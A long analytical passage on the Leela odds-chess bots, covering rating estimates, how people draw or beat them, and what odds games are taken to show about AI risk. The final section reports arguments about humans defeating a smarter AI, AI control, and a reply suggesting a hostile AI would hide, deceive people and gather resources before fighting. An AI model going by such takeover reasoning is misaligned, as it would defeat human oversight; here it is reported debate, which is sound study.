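After Jerusalem, Kaufman compared the rook-odds result with the same bot's blitz games against identified grandmasters in the world's top 50. Since February 2025 it had won 39 of these games, drawn 11 and lost nine, mostly with three minutes plus two seconds per move. The opponents' average rating was 2714, so the bot's performance rating was 2909, compared with 2321 in Jerusalem. A person would therefore need a rating of about 2900 to break even at rook odds in blitz, but only about 2300 with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move.

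The gap is 588 Elo. Kaufman wrote that the usual estimate for the difference between human play at these two speeds is about 500, and concluded that odds games increase it. This is plausible, because a player who is ahead must keep checking for traps and missing one can lose the whole advantage, but the evidence for the extra 88 points is weak. The two performance ratings have a combined standard error of about 70 Elo, and the blitz and classical players were different people. The gap would fall below 500 if the Jerusalem field as a whole was 100 points stronger than its average rating. It also falls below 500 if only the titled players count, because Leela performed at 2417 against them.

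Benjamin scored 10% at knight odds with 10'+3", a deficit of about 370 Elo, and 56% with 60'+30", a lead of about 45. He gained more than 400 Elo from having about seven times as long to think, although he may also have played more carefully in a public match.

Kaufman suggested that 10'+5" would be a fair time control for Nakamura at knight odds. Branislav Đošić, another forum member, questioned this because Nakamura's score at 3'+2" had put him 338 Elo behind, which Đošić thought was too much to recover. Kaufman estimated, as a rule of thumb, that tripling a person's time is worth about 200 Elo, and added that without the early resignations the score might have been 13–3, a deficit of about 255. That would still leave Nakamura 55 points behind at 10'+5", with an expected score of 42%.

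The table applies the rule to three other comparisons, assuming 60 moves per game.

| Games compared | Time per player | Human gain in the results | Gain by Kaufman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin at knight odds, 10'+3" and 60'+30" | 13 and 90 minutes | about 420 Elo | about 350 Elo |
| Rook odds, 3'+2" and 90'+30" | 5 and 120 minutes | about 590 Elo | about 580 Elo |
| Queen for knight, 3'+0" and 3'+1" | 3 and 4 minutes | over 100 Elo | about 50 Elo |

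The rule fits the results well across the two large differences in time, but in the queen-for-knight challenge, one extra second per move was worth at least twice as much as the rule predicts. This is partly because most people played the slower games after practising at the faster speeds. In games this long, increments are also worth more than the total minutes they add.

### The rating a person needs to break even

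Kaufman used the Jerusalem results to estimate the FIDE rating at which a person would score 50% in slow games:

| Handicap | 90'+30" | 45'+30" |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | about 2400 | about 2500 |
| Knight | about 2600 | about 2700 |

At 90'+30", that means an international master at rook odds and a strong grandmaster at knight odds. For two-knight odds, he suggested an adult with an established rating near 2000.

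The 31 games directly support the figure for rook odds. It lies between Leela's performance rating over all of them and its performance rating against titled players. The opponents were underrated, which is a good reason to choose the upper end of that range.

The figure for knight odds is much less certain. The win over Ben Ari, which Kaufman took as confirmation, is weak evidence, because a single win against a player rated 2463 would be unsurprising even if the true figure were 2450. The match with Benjamin is better evidence, and Leela performed at only about 2430 in it. The bot has improved since then. If search-contempt added 150 Elo in slow games, as Joshi estimated for online play, Leela would perform at about 2580, close to Kaufman's figure. But Joshi's estimate does not cover games in which people have an hour or more, and the gain may be smaller there.

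Very few of the bots' games were slow and competitive. The bots passed one million games on Lichess on 6 December 2025, and the queen-odds bot played almost 700,000 of them. The Benjamin match and the Jerusalem tournament had 46 games in total, only ten of them at knight odds.

The bots also kept changing while people played them. The queen-odds bot received a larger network on the day of the millionth game, which Kaufman estimated added about 50 Elo in tests against other bots. He regularly removes lines that score badly from the opening books, so a player who finds a good reply may not be able to use it for long. Benjamin's practice results at knight odds got slightly worse in January 2025, and Kaufman thought the improved book was the most likely reason.

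Almost all of these figures come from Kaufman, who also runs the bots. The games are public, so the scores are easy to check. Blass looked up Benjamin's practice games before the match and counted 34 losses and seven draws since New Year. He also corrected the rating Kaufman had given for Benjamin, and found two losses by the bot at 15'+10" to a player rated well below 2600.

Kaufman's choice of which games to count is harder to check. He often starts a tally at the bot's latest upgrade and includes only opponents above a certain rating. Both choices are reasonable for measuring the current version against strong players. But an upgrade that follows a bad run will often seem to help even if it does nothing, because results tend to return to their average. One example is the change of node limit after Benjamin's first day. Kaufman himself said the better results in the rest of the match might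 have been a coincidence.

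## How people draw with or beat the odds bots

Retraining apparently fixed one of Leela's worst faults in odds games, playing as if its missing bishops were still on the board. Other weaknesses are older than the odds bots. Rybka lost to Milov after making waiting moves in a blocked position, and Komodo without contempt accepted repetitions too soon. People have scored against the rebuilt bots by exploiting similar weaknesses, preparing particular openings, or playing well with an extra piece.

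### Navara's rules

In March 2024, David Navara won against the version of Leela that used an ordinary network and contempt. Sadler, who commentated on the match, lists five rules that Navara tried to follow in every game.

1. Keep the king safe. Mate ends the game whatever the material, so a direct attack is the odds-giver's quickest way to win. In a bullet game two days before the match, an opponent rated 2510 pushed the f-, h- and g-pawns within six moves. Leela's queen gave check on h5 on move 9, the black king had to walk to c7, and Leela won in 27 moves.
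2. Exchange queens when possible. The queen is the best piece for attacking two things at once, and Leela needs such threats to win material back.
3. Keep the position simple and quiet, so that fewer moves can go badly wrong. If a win takes 40 moves and each carries a 1% risk of a serious mistake, the player gets through 67% of the time. If the risk is 3%, the figure falls to 30%.
4. Create no technical weaknesses, such as pawns that other pawns cannot defend. They give Leela targets that it can attack without sacrificing anything. In game seven Navara had several isolated pawns and struggled to hold on to them all with one second added per move.
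5. Take care with time. Leela depends on errors, and people make more of them when they have to hurry. Navara was short of time in both of his losses.

These rules would help a player with an extra piece against almost anyone. ArnieChipmunk, a Lichess blogger and candidate master (the title below FIDE master), gives much the same advice for queen odds. In *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, he recommends staying calm, keeping the position simple and open, protecting the king and exchanging pieces.

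The rebuilt bots make this advice harder to follow. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange. ArnieChipmunk describes an opening in which Leela answered 1.e4 by moving a knight to c6 and returned it to the back rank by move three. He also reports that Nakamura wanted to avoid closed positions in his knight-odds match but could not, and found it very hard to exchange pieces.

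### Why Leela accepts early draws

A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times with the same player to move. Leela assumes an opponent who would score 50% at the given odds, so it accepts such a draw when its predicted score is below one half.

Accepting draws by repetition lowers Leela's score against weaker players. Suppose Leela is 400 Elo stronger than its opponent at the given odds and would score 91% by playing on. If it accepts a repetition in one game out of three and scores 91% in the others, its total falls to 77%, equivalent to a lead of only about 210 Elo.

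Kaufman thinks the effect can be much larger. In August 2025 he wrote in Restrepo's thread that the knight-odds bot might perform at about 3100 in blitz against players rated 2800. Against players rated 2000 who all aimed for draws, he thought it might perform at only 2400. By the Elo formula, a 3100 player would score 99.8% against players rated 2000 and a 2400 player would score 91%, so the drop would require a draw in about 18% of the games. Kaufman suggested reading his estimates as if players replayed every draw until somebody won, as they did in the nineteenth century.

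The team knew about this problem when it designed the bots. Kaufman explains in *What have you done with my achievements and triumphs?* that the goal was to win matches against very strong players, and a draw in a match helps neither side. The team could instead have Leela maximise its score against someone 300 Elo weaker. Its expected score at the start would then be 85%, and it would accept a draw only after its position had become much worse. Kaufman said the team would probably not make this change until the bots had won classical matches against grandmasters.

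According to the YouTube comment in Blass's thread on time controls, Leela would gain a little by refusing repetitions when its opponent has too little time left to deliver mate.

### Restrepo's locked positions

Pablo Restrepo plays on Lichess as Catecan and has a blitz rating of about 2080. He mostly aims for draws, and gets them by locking the pawns so that neither side can make progress. On 2 July 2025 he drew three games with LeelaRookOdds, played at three minutes each plus two seconds per move. Restrepo had White, and Leela started without its a8 rook. He posted the games in Kaufman's thread on Nakamura's rook-odds match.

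In the shortest game, Restrepo had pawns on c3, d4, e3 and f4 by move five. This is the Stonewall that Smerdon used against Komodo, with the colours reversed. Leela advanced its g-pawn to g4, and Restrepo put a knight on h4 and a pawn on g3. By move 26, white and black pawns blocked each other on the b-, c-, d-, f- and g-files, and none of those ten pawns could move.

Restrepo then moved a knight back and forth between f1 and d2. From d2 it attacked Leela's knight on e4, and each time Leela retreated to d6 instead of allowing an exchange. The same position occurred for the third time on move 31, with no captures by either side. Leela's tendency to avoid exchanges usually keeps a game complicated, but here it led to the repetition.

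The other two games took much longer. One lasted 85 moves, again without a capture. Restrepo spent 49 of his last 62 moves shuffling his king between g1 and h1, while Leela moved its king from f7 to a6 but could not break through. The third game ended on move 125.

Restrepo's results on the bots' leaderboard up to 20 August 2025, mostly from one-minute games, show how often this works.

| Odds | Wins | Draws | Losses | Restrepo's score |
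|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 13 | 5,617 | 4,696 | 27% |
| Queen for knight | 1 | 232 | 247 | 24% |
| Rook | 0 | 280 | 526 | 17% |
| Knight | 1 | 73 | 701 | 5% |

Restrepo led the table at rook odds with draws and no wins. Kaufman put the rook-odds bot at about 2950 on FIDE's scale in blitz, roughly 900 points above Restrepo's Lichess rating. A gap of that size predicts a score of 0.6%, but Restrepo scored 17%. The two rating scales differ, but not by nearly enough to explain this. Joel Benjamin, who led the table at queen odds and usually played at 8'+3", had only six draws in 528 games.

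A player who draws so often is hard to rank fairly. In a November 2024 discussion with Blass, Marco Giorgio suggested halving the rating change after every draw. Another player objected that this would make a win worth four draws.

The method does not always work. On 7 July 2025 Restrepo used the same set-up at queen odds and lost in 25 moves, in a game he posted in Kaufman's thread. On move 20 he put a knight on e5, and when Leela captured it, he recaptured with his d-pawn. That opened the diagonal to g1, which Leela's bishop immediately took control of. Leela then gave up a rook to clear the way for its other bishop to check on f3. Restrepo's king could not go to g1, and he resigned just before mate.

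Restrepo also tries to exchange Leela's knights, even if this leaves its bishops with open diagonals. Knights can jump over a wall of pawns, while bishops need a gap. In Restrepo's thread, M Ansari similarly recommends readily trading a bishop for a knight.

Leela itself often plays for closed positions. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that in the queen-for-knight games of March 2026, the engine headed for positions where its opponents could not see how to win without giving back material. An extra queen is worth much less when the pawns are locked and the queen has nothing to attack. Participants also found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela generally allowed a repetition if it was still far behind.

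Locked pawns therefore suit either side if it is happy with a draw. They are less useful to an odds-receiver who wants to win, unless pieces are also traded, as in Smerdon's Stonewall games.

### Openings and endgames prepared by repetition

ArnieChipmunk played for wins and got them by steering games toward the same positions. He first beat LeelaKnightOdds with White after about 150 attempts. He had noticed that Leela often developed its bishop to g7 and castled early, which gave him time to attack by pushing his h-pawn. He sometimes resigned on move two or three if the opening did not suit him.

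He needed far longer with Black. He settled on the Center Game (1.e4 e5 2.d4 exd4 3.Qxd4), an opening he had written a book about. One line led to an endgame in which he had returned his extra piece for a pawn but was still winning. He lost his first few attempts, then learned where to put his rook and pawns.

Leela kept following the same plan, which was not the best defence by Stockfish's evaluation. ArnieChipmunk realised that he could improve by one move per game and eventually win. He succeeded after almost a thousand games, with a total score of barely 1%. This understates his play, because he resigned most games almost immediately while waiting for the right opening.

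He had to wait because Leela varies its first moves. The settings that Leela Chess Zero published in early 2024 included a temperature of 0.8, which makes the engine choose partly at random. Each move's chance is proportional to its visits raised to the power of one over the temperature, so two moves with 80% and 20% of the visits would come up about 85% and 15% of the time. A prepared line therefore appears less often, but it can still work when it does.

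A few weeks later ArnieChipmunk also beat Leela with the b1 knight missing. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, he describes using the Philidor Countergambit (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 f5). Black offers a rook on move six, which was Morphy's idea. The opening has a terrible reputation in normal chess, but ArnieChipmunk had published an article about it and thought White's missing knight might make Black's counterattack work.

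He attributes this to Leela following ordinary opening theory at knight odds. Doing so is safe when the position stays closed but risky in sharp lines, where one missing piece can change the evaluation. He still needed several attempts, and even a rook endgame with three extra passed pawns took him dozens of moves to win.

Such lines may not last, because Kaufman keeps revising the opening book and a new network may prefer different moves.

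### Accurate play and Leela's own blunders

The five people who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem worked through the complications to reach winning endgames, according to Leela Chess Zero. They did not need a special line. One player had a queent against a rook, with opposite-coloured bishops, and took a long time to win.

All five had a Lichess accuracy of at least 97%, and the highest figure in a drawn game was 94%. But a high figure does not mean every move was the best one. A comment in Restrepo's thread cites a game in which the winner had 99% even though he played obviously inferior moves to force exchanges and let his queen get trapped because it simplified the position. The Jerusalem figures show only that the winners never lost much of their advantage at any point. Navara's rules are meant to help players do the same.

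People win some games because the bot makes an unprovoked blunder. On 14 August 2025 the queen-odds bot twice gave Restrepo a bishop by moving it where he could take it, once with a rook and once with a pawn. He won both games. Kaufman said that the team had seen such blunders on rare occasions and did not know whether search-contempt, another bug or the network caused them. The team usually cannot fix them because it cannot reproduce them.

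Testing is unlikely to find a flaw that appears in perhaps one game in a thousand. Leela would lose at most one point to it in a 1,000-game test, while chance alone typically shifts the total by about 14 points. An earlier blunder was easier to explain. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a level game in which Leela moved its queen after less than a tenth of a second. Its policy gave the bad move a probability of 90% and the bishop check that refuted it only 10%, and Leela did almost none of the searching that could have corrected this.

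### Whether exploiting mistakes makes Leela exploitable

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* argues that a player must become exploitable in order to exploit someone else, and uses rock-paper-scissors as its example. A player who chooses each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, and so gains nothing from an opponent's habits.

Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, always playing paper earns 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 per round. An opponent who notices can switch to scissors, and paper then earns −1. If the opponent does this in a share *q* of the rounds, paper pays only when

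0.25 × (1 − q) > q,

or when *q* is below 20%.

The rock-paper-scissors comparison does not fit the start of an odds game very well. Always playing paper gives up a guaranteed result of zero, but Leela has no such guarantee to give up in an objectively lost position. The argument applies better once Leela has equalised and could throw away a draw. It also applies against imperfect opponents who have learned Leela's habits, because a bad retreat makes the win easier if they know how to punish it.

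If this second risk were large, people would improve quickly with practice, and some do at queen odds. In Blass's thread, Kaufman describes a grandmaster known as Mikulas, who lost his first five blitz games, pulled ahead after hundreds more, and then scored nearly 50% at the faster 2'+2". Progress has been much slower at knight odds, even for grandmasters. The difference fits the theory that Leela takes more risks at queen odds, where its opponents are assumed to be weaker. But practice would help at queen odds in any case, because an extra queen is easier to win with than an extra knight once a player has learned to stay calm.

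The prepared wins fit the theory less well. They came at knight odds, where Leela plays fairly normal openings, and they depended on Leela repeating its moves. Any engine that repeats its moves could be beaten this way. The Center Game endgame may fit the theory better. ArnieChipmunk thinks Leela played its second-best defence because it had trained against people who make mistakes. He could test this by playing the same endgame against Stockfish to see how much longer he took to win.

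| Case | What it relies on | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|
| Navara's rules | accurate play | yes, but the player must win each game afresh |
| Restrepo's draws | Leela's assumption about its opponent | yes, thousands of times, for half a point each |
| Center Game endgame | Leela's repeated plan, then accurate play | probably, when the opening appears |
| Morphy's gambit | preparation in a sharp line | unknown, with one reported win |
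| Rook-odds wins in Jerusalem | accurate play | no common line reported |
| Bishops lost in August 2025 | an unexplained blunder | no |

Restrepo's draws are the only exploit here with a long record. They result from the opponent strength Leela is tuned for, and would probably become much rarer if the team tuned the bots for weaker players. Leela would then do worse against strong grandmasters, because it would turn down draws in positions it was more likely to lose.

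## What odds games have been taken to show about AI in general

Since 2023, writers on AI risk have used odds games to argue about whether people with more resources could defeat an AI smarter than they are. They have also used them to argue about whether a system that is superhuman in familiar conditions would still be so in unfamiliar ones.

### An extra queen against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, published in 2023 by the blogger titotal, makes the best-known resource argument. Titotal was rated 1200 in blitz and 1600 in rapid on Lichess, which an online converter put at about 1100 on FIDE's scale. Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3549, so by the Elo formula titotal would score about one point in 1.3 million level games. Titotal removed some of Stockfish's pieces with Lichess's board editor and played against the site's strongest setting, which gave the engine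 a second per move.

| Stockfish's missing material | Games | titotal's result | "Equivalent Elo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins, 1 loss | about 3900 |
| Two bishops | 4 described | 2 wins, 2 losses | about 3549 |
| Rook | about 50 | 1 win, 1 draw | about 2750 |
| Knight | a few | all lost | not given |

The last column gives the rating a player would need to do as well against Stockfish without a handicap. At queen odds, titotal avoided large blunders and exchanged pieces whenever possible. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would raise titotal's material advantage from 30% to 50%.

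The difference between the results at two-bishop odds and rook odds looks strange because textbooks value two bishops at only one point more than a rook. A reader replied that two bishops are worth far more than a rook at the start of a game. The Leela team later valued the two bishops at 7.0 and the rook at 4.6, which would explain the direction of the difference, but four games are too few to measure its size.

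The essay was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared a war between humanity and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to an amateur's game against a grandmaster, and thought the details hardly mattered because the amateur would lose. titotal answered that an amateur can win with an extra queen. People might have a similar advantage if they discovered a hostile AI early, while it still needed them for electricity and computers. A weaker AI under human control might also help them defeat a stronger one. titotal concludes only that the cleverer side would not obviously win, and concedes that the games show very little about what would count as a queen in a real conflict.

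*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reaches a similar conclusion by calculation. It rates AlphaZero at about 3500 and values a pawn at about 200 Elo. On these figures, AlphaZero should play at about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily.

### How the Leela bots changed the numbers

*When do brains beat brawn in chess?* also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a main subject. A user there called lc objected that Stockfish did not take into account that its opponent was a beginner, and suggested using the huge collections of online games to build an engine that set traps for players of a given rating. The writer Gwern Branwen agreed, and said experiments like titotal's gave lower bounds on what an engine could do at those odds.

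Results from human games had already made it clear that Stockfish was making poor use of its strength at queen odds. Kaufman, rated about 2400, breaks even at queen odds with players rated about 1000. By the Elo formula, someone rated 1100 should score 64% against him at those odds. titotal scored 90% against Stockfish, which is more than 1,000 points stronger than Kaufman. Other readers mentioned two grandmasters who gave up their queen early in every game on Chess.com. Aman Hambleton still climbed to 2100 and Hikaru Nakamura to 2500, though they usually got something for the queen and their games were fast.

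A queen-odds bot much like the one lc had imagined then appeared. A user called simplegeometry reported its strength in the essay's comments, and a later reader wrote that the bot had severely undermined the main result. Another reply quotes Kaufman's March 2025 estimates of the Lichess blitz rating a person needs to break even against Leela when it has White and each side gets five minutes plus three seconds a move: 2550 at queen odds, 3050 at rook odds and 3200 at knight odds.

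With a blitz rating of 1200, titotal would score about one point in 2,400 games at queen odds. With the rapid rating of 1600, it would be about one in 240. The formula is unreliable at such large rating gaps, and titotal's own games may have been slower, but titotal could not score anywhere near 90% in blitz. One reader, rated about 2100 on Lichess, beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first try but needed more than 50 games at 1'+1" to beat Leela once at queen odds. At 3'+2" the contest was fairly even.

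The AlphaZero calculation predicted that the queen-odds bot would play at a rating of 1500 and lose easily to a grandmaster. In blitz, however, the bot beat Jaan Ehlvest. With more time, at 10'+3", Joel Benjamin did win easily, scoring 94% against an earlier version. That score implies a rating of about 2000 for the bot, some 500 points higher than predicted.

titotal's more general claim, that some handicap is too large for any amount of skill, survives all this. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess describes losing repeatedly at queen odds, then beating Leela within about ten games when it started without its bishops and knights. This player thought a superhuman search was worth much less when it had few moves to choose from. Once some of Leela's remaining pieces had gone, it was possible to check every reply for danger.

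In chess, taking away a player's material also takes away some of the ways it can use its skill. The later results mainly show that it is hard to guess in advance how large an advantage will be decisive. Kaufman wrote in March 2025 that the best engine of a decade earlier had been about even with ordinary grandmasters in blitz at knight odds, and that anyone who had proposed queen odds at the time would have seemed to be joking.

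### Differences between chess and a real conflict

The analogy between odds games and real-world conflict has problems that a stronger engine would not fix. A chess player sees the whole board, cannot change the rules and cannot add pieces except by promoting a pawn. titotal acknowledges that secret information, new technology, defections and betrayal would all favour the cleverer side in the real world. One reply on LessWrong goes further, arguing that a cleverer side with few resources would look for allies, hide, deceive people and gather resources before it fought. An engine giving queen odds has to start the game a queen down, but an AI might be able to delay a conflict until it was no longer behind.

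The argument also assumes humanity would act as a single player. A player who receives odds controls all of their pieces, but governments and companies might disagree about whether there was a threat.

Other replies gave reasons to expect less from intelligence. Tic-tac-toe is so simple that any competent player can draw with any opponent. Many commenters thought the real world was at the opposite extreme, with so many possible actions that even a small advantage in intelligence would decide the outcome. One disagreed, because some events are too chaotic to predict. A much more intelligent forecaster might do no better than a meteorologist at predicting the weather on a particular day next year, so the extra intelligence might make little difference in a single contest.

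Thinking time also makes it harder to draw a general lesson from the size of the odds. By Kaufman's figures, the rating a person needs to break even at rook odds is almost 600 points lower in slow games than in blitz, and only the person uses the extra time. As one commenter pointed out, an AI outside chess would not have to wait for people to move and could act many times while they decided. Slow games are therefore a favourable case for people.

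*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025) applies odds chess to AI control, the plan of confining AI systems that may be hostile while using them for safety research. Its author calls the game a tiny analogue of that situation, with the extra pieces as the safeguards. The author's main doubts about control are that people may be unable to tell good research from research that only looks good, and that developers may keep making a confined system more capable when it fails to solve the problem. A chess result has no bearing on either doubt. The author still recommends a game against Leela to anyone who feels sure that structural advantages beat intelligence.

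### Two readings of poor odds play

The argument about unfamiliar conditions starts from the same failure. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* reports that its author, rated 1300, also beat Stockfish at queen odds, and suggests that the engine was too fixed in its usual play to adapt. It predicts that an engine trained to play with missing material would win easily. Branwen likewise noted on LessWrong that chess projects hardly train their engines on extreme handicaps. On this reading, the engine's skill depends on its training distribution, and other superhuman systems might fail in the same way when their circumstances change.

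lc's objection suggests a different explanation: Stockfish had the wrong aim, the best result against a perfect opponent. A LessWrong reader gave an example from practising endgames. When the engine is losing, its king often runs away from the action because this delays mate by as many moves as possible. The person then wins more easily, since the king is no longer there to defend. The engine has calculated correctly for a purpose that does not suit its opponent.

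The two readings predict different results from changes to the engine:

| Change or test | If skill is tied to familiar positions | If the engine has the wrong aim |
|---|---|---|
| Practice a knight down against an equal opponent | large gain | little gain |
| Same network, but the search assumes a weaker opponent | little gain | large gain |
| Retrained engine against near-perfect play | harder to beat | no harder to beat, perhaps easier |
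| A handicap absent from training | old faults return | most of the gain carries over |

Results from retraining alone cannot decide between the rows, because the Leela team changed the positions and the opponents together. The second row has the best evidence. Using WDL contempt and an ordinary network, Leela took points from David Navara, and in Joshi's experiment search-contempt raised the queen-odds win rate without searching extra nodes. If Joshi's experiment used the specialised network, that network had already been trained on positions without a queen, and its results still improved a great deal when the search stopped assuming perfect replies.

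The evidence in the last row is mixed. Leela coped with many handicaps it hadn't been trained on but did badly at two-rook odds. Unfamiliar positions seem to cause some of the trouble, though probably less than the engine's aim does.

Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board and win by capturing the king, is a useful comparison to odds games because both sides start with all their pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for this game that aims at a near-equilibrium strategy, one that no opponent can exploit much. In one position, Obscuro had a tactic that would win immediately at least half the time against any opponent, but would leave it three points of material down if it failed. The tactic was probably the best choice against a perfect player, but a slightly inferior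 endgame might have been a safer way to beat a much weaker one.

Obscuro also plays Black in a way that carries a small chance of losing in two moves, so even a beginner could beat it with luck. The paper acknowledges that a program designed to exploit weak players might do better against them. This argument rests on examples rather than match results, but a missing piece cannot be the cause of the weakness.

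Fortresses are a clearer case of missing knowledge. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra rooks but cannot make progress, and Black draws by moving the king back and forth. Until its search reaches the draw under the 50-move rule, Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White, which is wrong against any opponent. According to a comment under the post, developers test each change by having versions of Stockfish play each other, and code for recognising fortresses has not added enough strength to justify its complexity. The post concludes that an AI could have gaps a beginner would notice and still defeat people in a contest for control.

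A failed test can mean that a system lacks a skill, or that it has the skill but the wrong aim. In the first case, it needs more training before it becomes dangerous or useful in the new situation. In the second, changing its settings may be enough, as it partly was for Leela. Either way, titotal's games tested only an unmodified Stockfish.

### Whether search-contempt could make networks harder to attack

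Joshi proposes using search-contempt to repair such gaps. Search-contempt favours positions that the network misjudges. In self-play, these positions and the game results would enter the training data, so the next network should misjudge them less often. Joshi compares this to a network attacking itself, and suggests that it could make self-play systems less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which an opponent steers a program towards its mistakes.

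Joshi did not test whether training with search-contempt makes a network harder to attack, since that would first require training such a network, and no later test seems to have appeared. Researchers could train two networks on equal numbers of games, one with search-contempt and one without, then give an attacker the same computing budget against each. If the attacker won equally often against both, search-contempt would not have made the network harder to attack.

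Search-contempt may not catch every error, because it finds those that the engine's own longer search can expose. In Zahavy and colleagues' puzzle experiment, AlphaZero still predicted a loss in a drawn Penrose position after searching it, and nothing in search-contempt would have steered the engine toward that position. Training against a copy of the same network does have a benefit, however. KataGo's main developer explained in *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* that when one side gets more search, the other side also learns any trick it relies on too heavily, because both use the same network. The stronger side then has to learn general ways of using its advantage. The human-like opponents in Leela's odds training do not learn during the games, so a narrow trick can keep working.

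Joshi cites *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 paper by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, in which an attacker beat a strong Go program from an even start. The program must have lost through its own mistakes, whereas someone who beats Leela at odds starts from a won position. Pablo Restrepo's locked-pawn draws are closer to the Go attack because he repeatedly exploits a known habit of the bot, but he also starts with extra material.
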